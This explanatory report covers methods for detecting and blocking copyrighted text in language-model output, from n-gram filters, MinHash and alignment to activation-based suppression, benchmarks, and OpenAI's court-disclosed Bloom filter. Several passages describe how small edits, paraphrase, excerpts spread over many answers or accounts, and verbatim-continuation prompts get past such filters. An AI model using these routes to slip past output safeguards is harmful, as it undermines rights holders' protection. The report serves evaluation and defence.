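Normalisation takes almost no computing, less than any other way of catching altered copies. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a search of a web collection for passages from books that models had reproduced. On average, 61% of a book's passages seemed to be missing from the collection when the search required identical characters, but only 26% when it ignored capitals and punctuation. The stricter search had missed the other 35% because of differences such as curly versus straight quotation marks. Normalisation also causes few false positives, but it doesn't help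 when a word has changed.

Gapped n-grams can catch copies with scattered word changes, because they leave out one position in each run. For every run of ten tokens, the provider adds ten versions to the Bloom filter, each with a different token blanked out, and the software blanks out tokens in the model's output in the same way. If one token in ten is changed at random, gapping raises the share of runs that match from 35% to 74%. If every tenth token is changed, every run matches, because each contains exactly one change. An inserted or missing token still breaks most of the runs around it.

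The index becomes ten times larger. For 100,000 books, a Bloom filter with a collision rate of 0.001 would grow from 18 GB to 180 GB, more than twice the size of the suffix array. Checking ten times at each position would also cause about ten times as many collisions. Nine matching tokens out of ten are weaker evidence of copying than ten out of ten, so the filter would flag more stock phrases.

MinHash, a method for finding similar documents, does not use the position of a match. The program lists the short runs of words in each of two passages and divides the number they share by the number of different runs in both. The altered stair sentence keeps 23 of the original's 32 three-word runs, and the two versions together have 41 different runs, so their similarity is 23/41, or 56%. Two unrelated sentences would score close to zero. To avoid storing all the runs, the program applies perhaps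 128 hash functions to each passage's runs and keeps only the smallest result from each function. The share of functions that give both passages the same smallest result estimates their similarity.

The passages need to be of similar length, since 23 shared runs are a negligible fraction of the runs in a whole novel. The provider could cut the books into overlapping 50-word passages, starting one every 25 words. For 100,000 books that makes about 300 million passages, and storing 128 four-byte values for each takes about 150 GB. The runs also have to be short. SlimPajama's deduplication removed documents that were more than 80% similar when compared by 13-token runs, and Shilov and colleagues still found all those variants in what was left. Two passages that differ at every tenth word have no 13-word run in common, so they would score zero in this comparison.

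Alignment is probably the best remedy for small edits. The program finds short exact matches with the suffix array, joins those that come from the same part of the same book, and counts the differences in the gaps between them. Starting from five-word matches, it finds all four pieces of the altered stair sentence, which are 8, 9, 6 and 8 words long. One replaced word separates each piece from the next, so the program reports a single 34-word passage with three changes, which is long enough for a 25-word limit to catch.

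*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) similarly measures extraction by long near-verbatim blocks, because exact matching is too strict for outputs of many thousands of tokens. The blocks have to be long enough to rule out chance resemblance, so the method misses some real copies. This suits a study that has to prove memorisation, but a filter can accept shorter blocks if a match only causes the model to reword a sentence.

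Alignment would be far too slow without the exact matches as starting points. Comparing every token of a 500-token answer with every token of 100,000 books takes 5 trillion steps. Starting from five-word matches reduces this to a few thousand steps per match, and matches on common idioms are quickly discarded because the words around them don't align.

Text that follows a template causes more trouble. Shilov et al. give the example of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which are almost identical except for the name and a few details. A new article about one village could therefore align with a listed article about another for whole paragraphs, even if nothing was copied. Sports match reports and company announcements have the same problem. He et al. offer a way to choose the threshold. They measure copying against the overlap produced by a model trained only on public-domain and openly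 licensed text, which has had little chance to memorise protected books. A provider could run its aligner on such a model's output and tolerate the same level of resemblance.

### Paraphrase and translation

If the model rewrites the sentence as "Carrying his lamp and a book hidden beneath his coat, he descended the metal staircase and discovered a dry white feather on the bottom step", the output shares no run longer than two words with the novel, so alignment has as little to start from as it would with a translation.

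Copyright in a text normally covers translations of it. It may also cover a paraphrase that follows a novelist's scene detail by detail, but not one that only restates facts. A filter for paraphrases therefore has to distinguish borrowed expression from borrowed information, which is much harder than finding matching words.

One approach, *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), keeps the word order but accepts related words. It combines a suffix array with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. To search for "olympics gold medal", the program lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the collection. It extends each with words similar to "gold", discards every phrase the collection doesn't contain, and then does the same for "medal". Discarding phrases at each step keeps the number of candidates manageable.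 The program also accepts added and missing words, with a smaller penalty for words like "the" that carry little information.

In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these searches took less than 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.34 milliseconds for exact ones. The compressed index took 21.6 TB. At the same size per token, the 100,000 books would need about 160 GB. Checking every position of a 500-token answer could take up to two minutes at that search speed, though a smaller collection should be faster. The method is therefore better suited to rechecking suspicious passages than to screening everything.

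Its measure of similarity is also loose. Yoneda and colleagues give "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62, although they are different awards. A news report about a silver medallist could match an article about the winner even if neither was copied from the other.

An embedding represents a whole passage as one vector. The program compares the answer's vector with those of the protected passages and returns the nearest. At 1,000 two-byte numbers per passage, 300 million passages take about 600 GB before compression. The search can find a thorough paraphrase and, with a multilingual model, a translation. But Yoneda and colleagues classify such searches as matching only coarse topics, without regard to word order. Two independent reports of the same football match would have very similar vectors, so a filter that blocked on embeddings alone would stop the assistant from discussing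 the news.

Blocking exact runs reduces similarity of meaning a little. *SCOPE* measures how often each method beats a randomly chosen one at keeping the continuation's embedding far from the original's. When Llama 3 continued passages from books, the unprotected model won 7.5% of the comparisons, MemFree 53.0% and SCOPE's own method 70.8%. SCOPE's method identifies features of the model's internal activity that respond mainly to copyrighted text and switches them off during generation. It needs no blocklist at that stage, but it needs access to the model's internals, and a provider can't check its decisions against a particular work.

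The provider could instead have a second language model compare the answer with the few closest passages and judge whether it borrows the author's expression or only the facts. Each check requires another model run, which can add seconds to an answer. If the second model belongs to another company, the provider also has to send that company the user's conversation. The second model will also make mistakes, as experiments with plots have shown.

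### Copied plots and characters

A model can also tell an author's story in entirely new sentences. American courts protect plot and character to some extent, and Chen and colleagues cite the example of a 2017 case about a *Star Trek* fan film. The protection weakens as the resemblance becomes more general. The playwright in *Nichols* lost because the film shared little more with her play than a theme and some stock characters.

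To measure this kind of copying, Chen and colleagues extracted about 19 main events and nine characters from the CliffsNotes study guide for each of 118 novels. They gave models the beginning of a story based on one of the events and asked for an original continuation. A smaller language model then checked which events appeared in the continuation, while a program searched for the characters' names. A story counted as copying if it exceeded a threshold of five events or three characters, not counting characters named in the prompt.

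The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, along with the earlier test of near-exact copying. The last row is for Meta's own version, which had further training to follow instructions.

| Version | Near-exact text | Copied events | Copied characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| With MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| After further training, no filter | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

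MemFree removed nearly all the copied text but had no effect on copied stories. Further training reduced both, though not in every model. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, near-exact copying fell from 2.0% to 0.4%, which a provider tracking only exact matches would have recorded as an improvement, but copied events rose from 1.5% to 3.4% and copied characters from 1.4% to 4.5%.

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the prompts began with a scene from the book. Chen and colleagues also stress that shared events don't establish infringement. But models too small to reproduce much text still copied stories. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters copied near-exact text in 0.2% of cases and the book's characters in 4.5%.

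Checking for character names takes little compute and is accurate. When the program's results were compared with human judgements, 93% of the characters it found were in the story, and it found 95% of those present. But names also occur in reviews and school essays about the book, and a model can give the same character a new name.

Events are harder to detect reliably. The judging model found 87% of the events that human readers had identified, but only 68% of the events it reported were really in the story. Together with its overall accuracy of 89%, this implies that it wrongly reported about one in ten of the events that a story didn't contain. For a book with 19 listed events, that makes two false reports on average. If the errors were independent, an unrelated story would pass the five-event threshold about 1% of the time. If the story were compared with 100 books, the chance of at least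 one false match would be about two in three. This estimate is pessimistic, because errors should be rarer for books that have nothing in common with the story. Even so, the judge is not accurate enough to block answers, although it is adequate for comparing models in an experiment.

Comparing a story with 19 events in each of 100,000 books would also take 1.9 million checks, so the software would first have to pick a few likely books by their names or embeddings. *ISACL* (2025), a later method that tries to recognise copying from a model's internal states, still reports lower accuracy for copied events and characters than for copied text. For now, a provider can use a judge to select stories for human review, or to prompt the model for a more original version when a user has requested one.

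### Short excerpts that add up

In the last kind of miss, the copying is exact, but each excerpt is too short to be blocked. A limit on the total number of copied words, like the 40 suggested earlier, deals with this within one answer, but the count resets with the next. At 39 words per answer, a user could collect an 800-word news article in 21 answers. A 250-word song would take 28 answers at nine words each. A novel would take thousands, so the gap matters most for short works.

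Scattered excerpts can infringe copyright. In the case about Gerald Ford's memoirs, the copied words were spread across an article, and the Supreme Court considered them together. A court would probably treat a series of answers to one person the same way. It is less clear how it would treat excerpts that went to different people, each of whom received only a little.

The obvious remedy is to keep a running total of how much of each work a user has been shown. The software should count each position in the work only once, so that a student who keeps returning to one line of a poem doesn't use up the allowance. One bit per word is enough, which comes to 12.5 KB for a 100,000-word novel. Records for a million users with five novels each would take about 63 GB, and storing only the start and end of each excerpt would take far less.

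The extra searching takes more resources than the storage. The excerpts are too short for the ordinary filter to act on, so the software has to search the suffix array for every short match in every answer. Matches also accumulate without any copying. A user who asks for 20 answers a day receives 7,300 in a year. If one in a hundred contained a different ten-word phrase that also occurs in the same long novel, the total would reach 730 words. Old excerpts therefore need to expire, perhaps after a month, which lets a patient user keep the total low by waiting between requests.

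Keeping a total per user also creates a reading history that links an account to particular books, songs and articles, and somebody could steal it or demand it in a lawsuit. The provider can reduce the risk by storing codes in place of names and titles and by deleting entries early, but it can't keep a total without keeping some record of the person. People can also easily avoid the record by opening several accounts. Conversely, a company that builds its own chatbot on the provider's model may have thousands of readers behind one account, and together they would soon reach any limit meant for an individual.

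The software can avoid keeping a record of what each user has been shown by counting only how much of each book it has shown to all users combined. This total is a poor measure of copying. If 10,000 people each ask for a different 20-word quotation from a popular novel, the service has shown up to 200,000 words, twice the length of the book, but no reader has more than a sentence or two. Blocking the novel at that point would mean refusing the next person's request because of what others had read. A sudden rise in the total can still warn staff that someone may be collecting the text through many accounts, and they can then check recent requests for that book.

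## Measuring whether a filter works

A filter tested only on exact copies of listed books will probably score very well, but that score won't show how it handles a lyric with one changed word, an unlisted novel or a lawyer's request for the exact text of a statute. To cover these cases, a test needs five sets of text, each scored separately.

### Five sets of test text

The tester can check the index and the matching rule by feeding prepared text straight to the filter, because the tester knows the right result for every item. The tester can also prompt the model with prepared text while the filter is on, which tests the whole service, including what the model writes after the filter intervenes.

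The most basic test is whether the filter catches exact copies of listed works. The tester inserts excerpts from random places in the books into new text. If the limit is 25 words, some excerpts should have 24 words, some 25 and some several hundred, and some should span two consecutive pieces of a streamed answer. The filter should catch every excerpt of 25 words or more, so a single miss points to a fault. The excerpts should come from a different file of the book than the one in the index, because excerpts from the same file would contain the same scanning errors and the test wouldn't reveal them.

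Testing the filter on edited copies shows how quickly detection falls as the wording changes. The tester might replace one word in 20 in some excerpts and one in 10 in others, both at random and at even intervals. The tester might also include passages that the model changed because the filter blocked a token. Without these tests, a filter that turned every verbatim copy into a near-verbatim one would appear to work perfectly.

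To measure how much the blocklist leaves out, the tester picks unlisted works from an independent source, such as library loans or music charts, asks the model for text from each, and counts the copies that get through. Nearly all of them will, because an exact-match filter can't recognise an unlisted work unless it shares text with a listed one. Without this test, a blocklist of ten novels could score as well as one of 100,000.

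Testing the filter on ordinary answers reveals false positives. A filter that blocked everything would pass all the tests for copying but fail this one. The answers should come from the provider's own model and include code and factual explanations, since Aerni and colleagues found that models repeat more existing text than people do.

Legitimate quotations need a separate test set because they are rare in ordinary traffic. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 contains such a quotation, a filter that blocked all of them would add only one false positive per thousand answers, which a tester could easily overlook. In a set of 500 quotations, the same filter would produce 500 false positives. The set could include statutes, lines from Poe, credited extracts in book reviews and a user's own chapter with corrected punctuation.

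The provider should choose its match length using half of each set and report results from the other half. Otherwise it may pick a length that happens to suit those texts.

### Measures of copying

Take the altered opening of *The Green Ledger* from the first section, with "every" for "each" and "total" for "number".

The longest common run, which is the longest unbroken match with the original, has six words. The longest common subsequence allows gaps but keeps the word order, so it has 14. ROUGE-L turns the subsequence into a score between 0 and 1:

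$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2S}{m + n}$$

where $S$ is the number of words in the subsequence, and $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two texts. The altered sentence scores 28/32, or 0.875. The longest run suggests a minor overlap, but the high ROUGE-L score shows that most of the sentence is still there.

The score also depends on how much other text surrounds the copy. If the same sentence appears in a 100-word answer, ROUGE-L falls to 28/116, or 0.24, even though the model copied the same amount. The tester should therefore compare passages of similar length. He and colleagues score only the first 100 words, which limits this problem but misses any copying that starts later.

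The reported rate of copying also depends on the threshold. He et al. counted continuations with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.4 and reported 23.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Chen et al. used a threshold of 0.8 and reported 10.5% for Llama 3 70B. Both tests used popular novels, but because the thresholds differ, these two figures can't show which model copies more.

Most of these tests also compare the output only with the passage that follows the prompt in the original text, so the score stays low if the model copies a different chapter. When Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub, they avoided this problem by searching their whole collection for long quotations.

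To summarize the whole test, the tester can report the share of answers that contain a copied run longer than a set limit. If 3 answers out of 200 contain a copied run of more than 25 words, the share is 1.5%. The false positive rate should include only text that the filter should allow. Four wrong flags in 2,000 ordinary answers give a rate of two per thousand. Adding 2,000 copied passages to the total would halve that rate to one per thousand, although the filter would be no more accurate.

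### How an average can hide a long copy

Suppose a tester compares two filters on 1,000 answers each. With the first filter, the longest run of words that each answer shares with a protected book is five words, which is ordinary overlap. With the second, the longest run is four words in 999 answers and 500 words in the remaining one. The average longest run is 5.0 words for the first filter and 4.5 for the second, so the second looks better by this measure even though it let a 500-word copy through.

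In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2025) average only the results above the 95th percentile, because the legal risk may come from a few long extracts. In the example, the worst 50 answers average 5.0 words for the first filter and 13.9 for the second. The second filter now looks worse, but an average of 13.9 words still doesn't reveal a 500-word copy. The tester should also report the longest run in the whole test and the share of answers above several limits, such as 25, 50 and 100 words.

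### What zero observed copies prove

A test can find no copies even if the filter sometimes lets one through. If copies occur at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent outputs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is where the $3/n$ rule of thumb comes from:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

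If a tester finds no copies in 68,000 independent outputs, the bound is about 0.0044%, or one in 23,000. A service that gave a million similar answers a day could still produce up to 44 copies daily. If the tester had found one copy, the bound would be about $4.7/n$, or 0.0070%.

The outputs may not be independent, however. Suppose all 68,000 concern the same 710 works, about 96 per work. Whether a model can recite a novel depends largely on how often the text occurred in its training data, so 96 outputs about one novel provide less information than one output about each of 96 novels. To estimate the share of works affected, the tester should use 710 as the sample size. This raises the bound about a hundredfold, to 0.42%, so up to about 420 works in a library of 100,000 could be affected.

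Even that bound holds only if the tester chose the works at random and 96 outputs are enough to expose any work the model can copy. If the model copied a particular novel in 1% of its outputs, a test of 96 outputs would detect the copying only 62% of the time, and at 0.1% only 9% of the time.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Vijayavallabh makes the same point about a similar audit, which covers only prompts of a stated length at a fixed sampling temperature (a setting for how random the model's choices are). A bound from prompts that ask for plot summaries does not cover users who paste in the first page of a novel. To cover several kinds of prompt, Vijayavallabh suggests fixing the list in advance and combining the bounds. With ten kinds, each gets a tenth of the 5% allowance for error, which raises its bound from $3/n$ to $5.3/n$.

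### Methods that work without a blocklist of n-grams

Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, runs two models side by side. The "safe" model learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text, and the larger "risky" model learned from everything. For each token, the software combines their probabilities:

$$p(t) \propto p_{\text{safe}}(t)^{w} \; p_{\text{risky}}(t)^{1-w}$$

It keeps $w$ as low as it can without exceeding a budget for how far the result may differ from the safe model. Suppose only two words can come next in the lighthouse sentence. The risky model gives "morning" 97% and "day" 3%, while the safe model gives them 10% and 90%. With equal weights, the probability of "morning" drops to 65%. In ordinary text the models mostly agree, and the software saves the unused budget for later. If the prompt looks memorised, the answer starts with a negative budget, so the safe model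 has more influence at first. The method needs no list of works, but it does need a competent model with clean training data, the token probabilities of both models and enough memory to run them. It can also suppress rare facts that only the larger model can supply. Its designers did not consider protected text in the prompt, such as a retrieved news article.

He et al. prove that Anchored Decoding keeps its output within the budget, but Vijayavallabh found that the budget is too large to rule out copying. The budget is measured in nats. Reproducing a passage with certainty takes 160 nats if its probability under the safe model is $e^{-160}$. With an allowance of 3 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a budget of 600 nats, while the median 50-token stretch of a protected novel in the test required about 160. At that setting, the budget exceeded the amount required for all 758 passages,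 so the guarantee would have allowed the model to reproduce any of them with certainty. At 0.5 nats per token, the guarantee limits the chance of reproducing a typical 50-token stretch only to 63%. Anchored Decoding may still work well, but the evidence for that comes from experiments rather than the proof.

CP-Fuse, the method Abad and colleagues propose, combines two models trained on different protected works. One might be trained on the Harry Potter books and the other on *The Hobbit*. At each token, the software compares how probable the answer so far is under each model and gives less weight to the model that assigns it the higher probability. A passage that only one model has memorised is very improbable under the other, so the software is less likely to output it. Ordinary sentences are probable under both. CP-Fuse doesn't search a blocklist during generation, but the provider has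 to divide the protected works between two training sets so that no work is in both. That is difficult for a famous novel because quotations and pirated copies of it are all over the web. Training and running a second large model also makes the method expensive.

Another approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each token. ISACL uses them to detect copying, and SCOPE uses them to suppress it. SCOPE converts the activations into a longer list of features with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network. Most features are zero at any time, and each tends to respond to one concept. SCOPE scores each feature by how often it is higher on protected text than on general text, then selects the 1,000 highest-scoring features and sets them to zero when they become too active. A detector could instead flag the output at that point. Both uses require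 access to the model's internals, an autoencoder that fits the model, and samples of protected text.

Such features probably do not recognise copyright. SCOPE's general text consisted of exam questions, and the features it found correspond to elements such as dialogue and plot transitions, which Jane Austen's public-domain novels also contain. In the method's favour, suppressing the features hardly affected the model's answers about new articles from the same source, but answering questions about the news is a poor test of whether the model can still quote Austen.

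### Head-to-head tests

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* introduced CoTaEval, the earliest benchmark for comparing these methods. The model continues the beginning of a CNN article or book chapter, and eight measures compare the result with the original. The researchers simulated memorisation by training the model further on the blocklisted texts, and retrieval by putting the texts in the original model's prompt. They also had the model answer questions about the articles and summarise the chapters, because a filter should block an author's sentences without blocking the facts.

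No method did best on every measure. MemFree reduced copying but didn't eliminate it, and neither did instructing the model not to reproduce protected text. Unlearning and adding random noise to the probabilities of the most likely tokens both reduced copying, but they also greatly reduced the model's factual knowledge. A method called R-CAD retrieves a similar protected passage and lowers the probability of the tokens that the passage makes more likely. It worked well but risked making the model's answers less useful. It also slowed generation, by half in a later study by He and colleagues.

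In tests of MemFree at several match lengths, He and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and excerpts from 16 novels. They also had the model write biographies and measured the share of facts that search results supported. Another model scored Llama's continuations of the novels for fluency on a scale of 1 to 5. The Anchored Decoding results below use 3 nats per token.

| Method | Continuations with ROUGE-L of at least 0.4 | Average longest run, in words | Supported facts | Fluency |
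|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 23.0% | 10.7 | 52.0% | 4.0 |
| MemFree, 10 tokens | 13.7% | 7.6 | 51.1% | 3.9 |
| MemFree, 5 tokens | 11.4% | 6.6 | 44.6% | 3.8 |
| MemFree, 3 tokens | 1.7% | 2.6 | 36.8% | 3.2 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.1% | 2.3 | 19.8% | 3.2 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.9% | 2.2 | 52.7% | 4.0 |
| Safe model alone | 0.0% | 1.7 | 9.4% | 3.0 |

He et al. wanted each method to close at least 75% of the gap in copying between the unprotected model and the safe one. Averaged over their six measures, MemFree closed about 37% of the gap when it blocked runs of ten tokens, 47% at five and 90% at three. Only the three-token filter met the target, but runs of three tokens are so common that blocking them badly damaged the biographies. CP-Fuse did poorly on facts, but the test didn't suit it because it is designed for two equally capable models, and one of the two here was the small safe model.

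Abad and colleagues tested CP-Fuse under conditions that were more favorable to it and made copying much more likely. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 3,000 examples each, with 50 passes through the data. Without protection, the longest exact matches in the worst 5% of stories averaged 1,316 characters for one of the two sets. MemFree cut this to 64 characters and CP-Fuse to 28.

A test on Python code shows why edited copies must be measured separately. MemFree reduced the longest exact matches from 1,470 characters to 165, but the score from a plagiarism detector only fell from 1.00 to 0.99. CP-Fuse lowered that score to 0.03. MemFree also made the programs less reliable. On one set of new programming problems, the model solved 43% without protection, 32% with MemFree and 47% with CP-Fuse. In one failed program, MemFree changed the variable `s` to `S`, which didn't exist. Another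 converted a text to lower case and then counted a capital letter in it, so the count was zero for every letter.

The test of SCOPE used CoTaEval's articles and chapters. Win rates are against randomly chosen competitors, averaged over three measures of similarity to the original. On news articles with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average win rate was 70.2% for SCOPE, 64.3% for MemFree and 16.3% for the unprotected model. SCOPE's lead over MemFree was larger for books. On questions about the protected articles, the model scored 59.3 without protection, 59.2 with SCOPE and 53.5 with MemFree.

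A win rate ranks the methods but doesn't measure how much copying remains. A method could win most comparisons and still let through a 100-word copy, or it could win by trivial margins in a test where no model copied anything. The second possibility is a concern here because Llama 3 of this size reproduced near-exact text in only 0.2% of cases in Chen and colleagues' test with novels. SCOPE's lead may therefore partly reflect small differences between texts that nobody would call copies.

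### Whether the blocklists were realistic

MemFree can only block text on its list, and the lists in these tests differed greatly. Abad and colleagues listed all the training examples, so the list covered every text the models had been made to memorise. CoTaEval also lists the works it tests, as if their owners had asked for protection. Both designs show how exact matching performs with complete coverage, but they don't measure what happens when a work is missing from the list.

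He and colleagues didn't know what Llama's training data contained, so they built a substitute from Books3, a large collection of books. A search program picked the passage most similar to each prompt, and these passages together formed the blocklist. A passage that resembles the prompt may not include the words that follow it in the novel, and the results suggest that those words were often missing. At a match length of five tokens, MemFree allows at most four listed tokens in a row, or about 18 characters, yet the longest match averaged 36 characters. MemFree's poor scores are therefore probably due more to gaps in the blocklist than to exact matching. With the full novels in the index, MemFree would have stopped many more verbatim copies, although some would have become near-verbatim ones.

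A deployed blocklist would also be much larger than Abad and colleagues' 6,000 examples per test. It would hold several editions of the same books, thousands of stock phrases and many quotations from free texts, so it would interfere with more ordinary answers. These tests would miss much of that interference, because biographies, summaries and short factual answers seldom require a long exact quotation.

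For a more realistic test, a provider could remove a random fifth of the works from a test copy of its own index, then prompt the model for text from both the removed and the remaining works. Because the works are chosen at random, any large difference in how often copies reach the user comes from the blocklist and not from the fame of the books. This test still doesn't replace an independent sample of unlisted works, since authors who never asked for protection may differ from those who did.

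## Filters in commercial products: what is known

Most companies publish little about their output filters. OpenAI's filter is the best documented because the company's lawyers have had to describe it in court, in lawsuits brought by authors and news publishers. A dozen of these cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence.

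Nearly every public statement about the filter comes from one of the two parties, often with key words redacted. The models at issue range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the record is more informative about the filter's early years than about anything OpenAI runs now.

### OpenAI's account

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to rule that training on the authors' books was fair use. Its motion lists four measures against "regurgitation", the company's word for reproducing training text. OpenAI has removed duplicates from its training data since at least 2019, and near-duplicates since GPT-3. For later models it also looked for much-quoted phrases, such as passages that many book reviews repeat. It orders the training data so that an excerpt isn't used again until the model has been trained on the rest of the data. After that, it trains the model to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted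 text.

The fourth measure is a Bloom filter that checks text as the model generates it. OpenAI calls it a fail-safe. OpenAI considers it infeasible to compare every output with the hundreds of billions or trillions of words in its training data, so the filter holds only sequences that internal tests found more susceptible to regurgitation.

Memory requirements support the decision to use a subset. The standard formula gives a Bloom filter size of 1.8 TB for a trillion n-grams at a collision rate of 0.001, and 1.8 GB for a billion. OLMoTrace shows that an exact search of a whole training set is possible, but at more than four seconds per answer, it would be very expensive for a service with over a billion users.

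Choosing sequences by testing the model is more direct than choosing them by counting repetitions, as MemFree does, and it keeps the list short. But the filter can miss passages that the tests failed to draw out, and a new model may have memorised different passages, so OpenAI would need to repeat the tests for each model. The motion mentions only sequences from the training data. If the list contains nothing else, it doesn't cover new articles that ChatGPT fetches from the web.

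Like repetition counts, such tests can't show who owns a passage. OpenAI gives the Gettysburg Address as an example of text a model might memorise, but doesn't say whether anyone removed such public-domain texts from the list.

The motion also omits the match length, the size of the list, the collision rate and what happens after a match. It doesn't mention a second, exact search to confirm hits and identify their source.

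### Project Giraffe

The filter came out of an internal OpenAI effort called Project Giraffe. The News Plaintiffs (2026), who include The New York Times, the Daily News papers, The Intercept, Ziff Davis and the Center for Investigative Reporting, say the project began in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They rely on testimony from Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who worked on it. The public version of their motion leaves out most of his testimony, including the word for the type of filter. OpenAI disclosed that word two months later in its motion against the authors.

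Monaco first testified on OpenAI's behalf in January 2026. According to Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026), he couldn't identify what the filter contained beyond "the first few sentences of" something redacted in the public copy. He also couldn't determine whether it included New York Times articles, or estimate how many evaluations OpenAI had run on it. He had prepared for between two and five hours and had spoken only to his lawyers. Wang found him insufficiently prepared and criticised OpenAI's counsel, who had objected more than 200 times. She ordered a further session and put off any decision on sanctions.

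The phrase about the first few sentences may be the most informative detail in the record, even with its ending redacted. If it refers to articles or books, a filter that held only their openings would be small and would stop a model from reciting a text from the beginning, which is probably what most people who ask for a text want. It would not stop the model from reciting the next paragraph to a user who pasted in the opening and asked for it. But the redacted words might refer to something else, and Monaco's answer shows only what he knew in January, which may not be everything the filter held.

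The publishers gave a fuller account after his second session, in April. They say OpenAI searched its training data for their articles, then "pruned" the results to keep only text whose likelihood of regurgitation was above a threshold. This matches OpenAI's own description of how it filled the filter. The publishers also say the company built tools to strip personal details from ChatGPT conversations, and that by June 2023 it had a set of 78 million conversations. A second set held 10 million. OpenAI used such conversations in its evaluations, but the results are hidden in the public version of the motion.

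The filter's contents seem to have changed after the lawsuits began. MediaPost quotes a memo in which the publishers complain that OpenAI then added "Plaintiff-specific" blocks and filters, which made it harder to obtain output containing their work. This is partly a success for the publishers, since the filter now covers their articles. But The New York Times may now be one of the best-protected newspapers, in which case testing ChatGPT with its articles wouldn't show how well the filter protects a local paper that never sued.

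### Copies in users' conversations

Both sides searched real ChatGPT conversations for the works in the lawsuits. All the results below, including the plaintiffs' counts, come from OpenAI's two September motions.

| Who searched | Works | Conversations | Copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 20 million | 24 | 1 in 830,000 |
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 20 million | 14 | 1 in 1.4 million |
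| The authors | 212 books | 108 million | 31 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| The New York Times and Daily News | Their articles | Not given | Not given | 1 in 910,000 |
| Ziff Davis | Its articles | Not given | Not given | 1 in 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Its articles | Not given | Not given | 1 in 12.5 million |
| The Intercept | Its articles | Not given | Not given | 1 in 50 million |

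The news copies are verbatim, while the 14 copies from books include some that are near-verbatim. The Intercept's rate is lower than one copy in 20 million conversations, so its expert must have searched more than 20 million.

The copies were short. The two longest from news articles had 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 from books, 12 had at most 32 words, and the other two had 67 and 122. OpenAI adds that none amounted to more than 0.017% of a book, but 122 words would be that small a share only if the book had about 718,000 words, more than twice the length the motion gives for *A Game of Thrones*. One of the figures is probably wrong, though 122 words would still be a tiny part of any novel.

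Even a rate of one in 830,000 can produce many copies on a service of this size. A billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies of these publishers' articles, not counting copies from newspapers outside the case. The searches are still good evidence that ChatGPT users seldom received long verbatim passages from these works.

### Prompts designed to produce copies

OpenAI's expert also sent the models prompts on 710 randomly chosen news articles. He found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs, though a sample of that size can't rule out copying from up to about 0.4% of articles. In a harder test, he sent over 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 works, one from each of the publishers' outlets. The model reproduced 2.3% of the text on average, or about 18 words of an 800-word article.

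According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, models that the public can't use, and settings available only through the API, the interface for software developers. They obtained partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles tested, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each. OpenAI presents this as proof that copying is hard, but the case involves millions of articles, and 2.6% of a million is 26,000. Some articles could also have come out nearly whole despite the low average, and the motion doesn't give the longest passage from these tests.

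For books, the authors' expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts. Nearly all contained a passage from one of the books and an instruction to continue it verbatim. The longest unbroken copy was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, which OpenAI points out is only 0.62% of the novel.

The length of that passage is more useful than the percentage for assessing the filter. An exact-match filter that held the passage would have found a match at any sensible match length, long before the model reached 1,899 words. So either the filter wasn't running in that test, which is plausible if OpenAI applies it only in ChatGPT, or it didn't contain that part of the book, which is plausible if it holds only selected sequences. Public information isn't enough to tell which is right. Monaco couldn't confirm in January whether OpenAI had run similar evaluations on conversations from the API.

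### What the filter had already removed

The logs contain only the copies that got past OpenAI's safeguards, so the rates in the table measure the whole service, including its refusals and filter. They don't measure how often the model would copy without those safeguards.

A comparison with conversations from before the filter would help. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it put the filter in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These are presumably the Giraffe sets of 78 million and 10 million conversations, since the totals match.

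The authors' search may help show whether the filter was stopping most copies. They searched 108 million conversations, which equals the 20 million in the main sample plus the 88 million in the earlier logs. OpenAI says only that their sample was larger than its own and overlapped with it. If they did search both sets, and their 31 copies include the 14 that OpenAI's expert found, then the earlier logs yielded 17 copies. That is about one in 5 million conversations, compared with one in 1.4 million for the main sample. If the filter had been stopping most copies, the rate should have been higher before it existed.

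This calculation depends on a guess about the samples, and the two sides may have counted differently. For example, the authors might have ignored short matches that OpenAI's expert included. People's use of ChatGPT also changed a great deal in its first two years. Still, the calculation is a reason to doubt that the filter alone explains the low rates for books. Training the model to refuse may have lowered them more, or perhaps very few people asked for the text of a novel.

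The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. If the main sample of 20 million covers the same period, it includes conversations from before and after OpenAI switched the filter on, and a single rate for the whole sample would obscure any effect. Separate counts for before and after that date would be more useful.

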